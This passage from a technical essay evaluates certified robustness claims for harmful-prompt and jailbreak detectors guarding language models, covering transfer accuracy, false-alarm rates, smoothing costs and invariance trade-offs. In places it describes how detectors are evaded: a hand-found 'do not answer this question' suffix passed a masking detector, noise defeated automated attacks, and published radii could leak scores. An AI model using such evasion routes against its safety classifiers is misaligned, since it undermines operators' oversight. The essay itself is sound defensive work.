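| TomGibbs | WildGuardMix | 57.3% | 8.2% | 81.9% |
| TomGibbs | BeaverTails | 57.8% | 2.9% | 91.1% |

Even the average of 70.3% is too favourable, because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts. The head reached 92.5% and 90.6% when transferred between them. The average for the other ten transfers is 66.1%. A classifier that labelled every input harmful would have been right 56.6% of the time on those ten.

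After fine-tuning, the harmful and benign examples in WildGuardMix formed two almost separate groups. Their silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. A classifier head trained on such data can have large certified radii for nearly every familiar prompt and still misclassify almost a third of the BeaverTails inputs.

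Some of the errors come from a badly placed threshold. The head trained on TomGibbs misses few harmful inputs from BeaverTails only because it flags nearly everything. A defender could correct the threshold with a sample of benign inputs from the new source, without seeing any of its attacks. But moving the threshold can't change the order of the scores. Averaged over the 12 transfers, a random harmful input scored higher than a random benign one only 76% of the time, so a threshold strict enough for a 0.1% false-alarm rate would probably miss most harmful inputs.

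Qiu and Li also tried replacing the linear head with a rule that compares an input's distances to typical harmful and benign examples. This raised average accuracy to 71.9%. The share of benign inputs flagged fell to 32.6%, but the share of harmful inputs missed rose to 26.1%, so the change isn't clearly an improvement for a defender who mainly fears missed attacks.

These transfers change the definition of harm as well as the type of attack. BeaverTails labels the answer in the context of its question, so the same question can appear in both a harmful pair and a benign one, whereas WildGuardMix labels the prompt alone. This difference accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues changed the attackers but kept the subject and the kind of input the same, which helps explain why their probe did so much better. A new jailbreak aimed at a deployed classifier probably falls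 between these two tests, since the operator's definition of harm stays the same but the attacker can choose any format.

### Leave out whole kinds of attack

To test a classifier on unfamiliar attacks, the defender can group the attacks by technique, train the classifier without one group, and count how many prompts from that group it misses. A random split can't test this, because it puts prompts made from the same template in both the training and the test set. Repeating the test for each group takes little compute for a linear probe on a frozen model. If the encoder was fine-tuned on attacks, as in Qiu and Li's experiments, the defender has to repeat the fine-tuning as well. The defender should set the threshold using only benign traffic, since nobody can tune it on an attack that hasn't happened yet.

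When whole attack techniques are left out of training, the number of techniques tested matters more than the number of prompts. If a classifier detects all 12 left-out techniques, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of techniques that get past it is still 22% at 95% confidence, even with thousands of prompts per technique. The bound also assumes that the next technique is drawn at random from the same population as the first 12, whereas attackers try many techniques and keep the ones that work.

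## Judge a published certificate

A claim such as "our detector is certified robust at radius 0.4 for 95% of harmful prompts" can be true and still be of little use to an operator. The checks below begin with those a reader can settle from the documentation, since a bad answer to an early check makes the later ones unnecessary.

### Find the space and the texts inside the radius

A radius of 0.4 is probably a distance between representations, since token and character edits are counted in whole numbers. The developer therefore has to state the norm and the scaling. If every representation has length 1, a text within a Euclidean distance of 0.4 has a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 to the original. If representations have length 50, 0.4 is less than 1% of that length, and the region may contain no other text. In the maximum norm, 0.4 would be suspiciously large for vectors of length 1 with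 4,096 coordinates. A typical coordinate has a size of about 1/64, so unless a few coordinates dominate, the region would contain nearly every text and the detector would have to flag them all.

The developer can measure how much the radius covers by encoding every single-token substitution of some test prompts and counting how many stay within 0.4 of the original. If 30% do, the certificate doesn't cover the other 70%, although the detector may still flag many of them. Repeating the count with paraphrases and role-play versions shows what share of realistic attacks the radius covers.

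A radius stated as a number of added tokens needs a different check, because it must hold for every suffix up to that length. Chen and colleagues describe a defence that deletes the last two tokens of every prompt. This removes any suffix of exactly two tokens, but if the suffix is one token long, it also deletes the last token of the request. A certificate should therefore report the smallest radius over all suffix lengths.

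### Ask what the 95% counts

A certificate can apply to a wrong label, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025). The developer's 95% might therefore consist of 85% of harmful prompts certified as harmful and 10% certified as benign. In that case, certified accuracy is only 85%, because the classifier is guaranteed to miss the prompts certified as benign.

For the same reason, a certificate computed on live traffic can't show whether a prompt is an attack. If an attacker moves a prompt far enough past the boundary, the detector certifies the altered prompt as benign. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can guide an attacker's search by showing where no successful attack exists. With a linear head, a radius shown to users would reveal the score up to a constant factor, so an operator should keep the radii of individual prompts private.

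Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish three things that people call a certified defence: training that minimises the worst-case loss, a certified share of a test set, and a run-time check that withholds the decision when the proof fails. The developer's figure is the second of these, so it depends on the test set. If it comes from 95 successes among 100 independently drawn prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to 98% and applies only to prompts of that kind.

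### Put both error rates at the same threshold

With a linear head, a certificate at radius 0.4 requires a score at least 0.4·‖w‖ above the operating threshold. If ‖w‖ is 5 and the threshold is 0, the score must be at least 2. A certified accuracy of 95% then means that 95% of harmful prompts score at least 2, which is the ordinary detection rate at a threshold of 2.

This makes it easy to pair a certified accuracy with a false-positive rate from a different threshold. Suppose the detector flags 6% of benign prompts at a threshold of 0, and 0.1% at a threshold of 2. The developer may report 95% certified accuracy with a false-positive rate of 6%. To operate at 0.1%, they have to raise the threshold to 2. The certificate then requires a score of at least 4, so the certified accuracy could be far below 95%. The mean radius of about 2 for Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o detector, for example, depended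 on a threshold of 0.000046.

A stream of one million prompts in which 1 in 1,000 is harmful contains 1,000 harmful prompts and 999,000 benign ones. In the table, the detector is assumed to catch 95% of the harmful prompts.

| False-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 6% | 950 | 59,940 | 1.6% |

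At one minute per flag, a reviewer would need about 32 hours for the first row and more than 1,000 hours for the second. The ratio of false alarms to harmful prompts caught gets worse when harmful prompts are rarer. If only 1 prompt in 100,000 is harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.1% still produces about 1,000 false alarms, but the detector catches only nine or ten harmful prompts.

Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what a flag does. The first-stage probe of Cunningham and colleagues flags 5.5%, which is tolerable because a second classifier checks those flags. The limit is much tighter when a flag leads directly to a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier system's refusal rate of 0.38%, or 3,800 per million, limited its use. In the invented stream, a second stage that wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms would reduce them from 59,940 to about 600, but it could also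 wrongly clear some of the 950 harmful prompts.

The false-positive rate also depends on which prompts the developer measured it on. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and on production traffic these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. An operator should measure the rate on their own benign prompts, at the threshold used for the certificate.

### Count the copies

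A head with a closed-form radius classifies each prompt once. A radius of 0.4 could also come from Gaussian smoothing of the representations, where the radius equals σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25, the vote share p must be at least 94.5%. To establish this with 99.9% confidence, the developer needs 123 noisy copies of each representation if all the votes agree, and more if they don't. At 10,000 classifications per second, one million prompts take 100 seconds without smoothing and about three and a half hours with 123 copies each. With a million copies each, the number Chen and colleagues used for their certificates, the same prompts would take about three years.

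Developers may therefore use many copies of a prompt for certification but only a few for live decisions, which weakens the guarantee near the edge of the radius. They should state both numbers and the chance that a live vote differs from the certified decision.

Erase-and-check needs no random copies, but it makes many checks per prompt, and each adds to the risk of a false alarm.

### Compare the certified system with the one in use

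The simplest mismatch between the certified and deployed systems occurs when an operator finds the smoothed classifier's vote too slow and deploys the base classifier instead, to which none of the smoothed classifier's certificates apply. A linear probe can lose its certificates even if its weights stay the same, because updating the underlying language model changes every representation. The tokenizer and the operating threshold must also match those used in the proof.

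A certificate may cover a different event from the one the operator wants to prevent. Chen and colleagues discuss certifying that a language model won't begin its answer with "sure", the word that many automated attacks try to elicit. They point out that this doesn't help against an attack with a different target. Similarly, the operator of a certified detector wants the whole system to withhold harmful answers, but the proof covers only the detector.

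Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop other security measures. Mangal and colleagues argue that security-critical uses should at least require certificates for small, norm-bounded changes, partly because nobody can formally define similarity of meaning. Both positions can hold if the developer states which changes the proof covers. Mangal and colleagues' argument is weaker for text than for images, because a prompt's author can't make an arbitrarily small change to the prompt's representation.

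### When a larger radius is worse

If a certified radius includes an edit that changes the correct label, the classifier must get one of the two prompts wrong, as with the two pipe-bomb questions. For example, "How can I open a bank account in my father's name without his consent?" becomes an ordinary question when "with" replaces "without". The best radius is the largest one that excludes all such edits.

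Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two errors. A classifier is too sensitive if its label changes when the correct one doesn't, and too invariant if its label stays the same when the correct one changes. A single radius could prevent both errors only if the distance always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with such a distance could label each input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

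They tested the conflict on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An automated search altered 100 images to look more like a different digit, and 40 people labelled the results. For 37 of the images, at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. A network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of this size gave 96 of the 100 images their original label, so it agreed with people on only 63%. The proof was correct that the network's labels would not change, but some of the alterations had made those labels wrong. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%.

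Certified accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the test set contained no such altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network can rely on a feature that is stable and predicts the class in the data but doesn't define it, such as the number of bright pixels in an "8". A prompt classifier can rely on a prompt's subject in the same way. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse on the altered images than an undefended one.

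Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same conflict in text. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A synonym attack may replace any number of words and succeeds if the model's label changes. An antonym attack may replace only one word and succeeds if the label stays the same. They compared ordinary training with three other methods. SAFER's training uses random synonyms, A2T trains on example attacks, and their own balanced method pulls synonym versions of a text towards the original and pushes antonym versions away.

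| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
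| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks and the worst against antonym attacks. Accuracy on unaltered text barely moved, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the change. A2T training made synonym attacks less successful and hardly affected antonym attacks, so the conflict isn't inevitable at every level of robustness. SAFER's result may partly reflect its synonym lists, which Chen, Ji and Evans took from neighbouring GloVe vectors, which can include antonyms. Some antonym attacks were also counted as successful when the model's decision was correct, because an antonym doesn't always change the relation between two sentences.

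None of this work tested harmful prompts. Chen, Ji and Evans tried a collection of toxic comments but left it out because adding toxic words already fooled the models almost every time.

For harmful prompts, the closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' certificates. When GPT-4o restored masked prompts before they reached the detector, the mean certified radius rose to 2.76 substitutions. By their own annotation, the harmful meaning survives only 2.12 substitutions, so at least some certificates must cover texts that they would no longer call harmful. GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context after the words that made it harmful are gone. The annotation is only a rough guide, since they made one estimate per prompt and didn't measure agreement between annotators.

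An over-large radius does more harm when ordinary users are likely to write the texts inside it. Chen and colleagues argue that "tell me how to make a bomb. Do not answer this" may reasonably count as benign, but flagging it would inconvenience very few people. Flagging the question about opening an account with consent would affect real customers. A developer can test for this by writing a benign near-twin of each harmful test prompt and encoding it. If 12 of 100 twins lie within 0.4 of a prompt certified as harmful, the certificate guarantees 12 false alarms. The danger grows if the developer also advertises a radius for benign prompts, because changing "with" back to "without" then produces a harmful request that provably passes.

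### Put an attack beside the proof

If an attack restricted to the certified region leaves the invented detector with 96%, its true worst case on the test set is between the certified 95% and 96%. If the attack leaves it with only 80%, the claim of 95% is false. The attack also tests the proof and the code, which matters because published certificates can contain errors. A second attack that can reword the whole prompt tests the detector outside the region.

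Mangal and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack depends on the best attack available at the time of the test. A valid certificate still holds when someone invents a better attack. Accuracy measured with a weaker attack can be far too optimistic. Most of the deterministic defences that Chen and colleagues tested fell to nearly 0% accuracy under an attack with full access.

Randomised defences can keep a high score under the same attack because randomness makes it hard to tell which changes to a prompt help. An automated search improves a prompt in small steps, keeping the changes that appear to help. Suppose one change raises the share of random copies that pass from 50% to 51%. If the attacker tests both versions on 100 copies each, the difference between the two measured shares has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the search often keeps the worse version.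 Reducing that error to half a point takes 20,000 copies of each version, or ten million classifications for a step that compares 500 candidates. If the search stops earlier without finding a successful prompt, the defence is scored as robust even if such a prompt exists.

Chen and colleagues found such a prompt by hand. Their masking detector classified "how to make a bomb" followed by "do not answer this question" as safe, although their automated attack had rarely succeeded against it. They also warn against ranking randomised defences by these scores, because the higher-scoring one may only be noisier. A developer who reports an attack on a randomised detector should therefore state how many copies the attacker averaged over, and whether adding more copies still changed the result.

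With matching figures, the invented claim might read: "At the threshold in use, which flags 0.1% of benign traffic, the deployed detector catches 93% of 2,000 direct harmful requests. It provably catches 81% after any two word edits. It catches 86% under our best attack within two edits, and 40% under free rewording." An operator could plan with this version, although it sounds weaker than 95% at radius 0.4.
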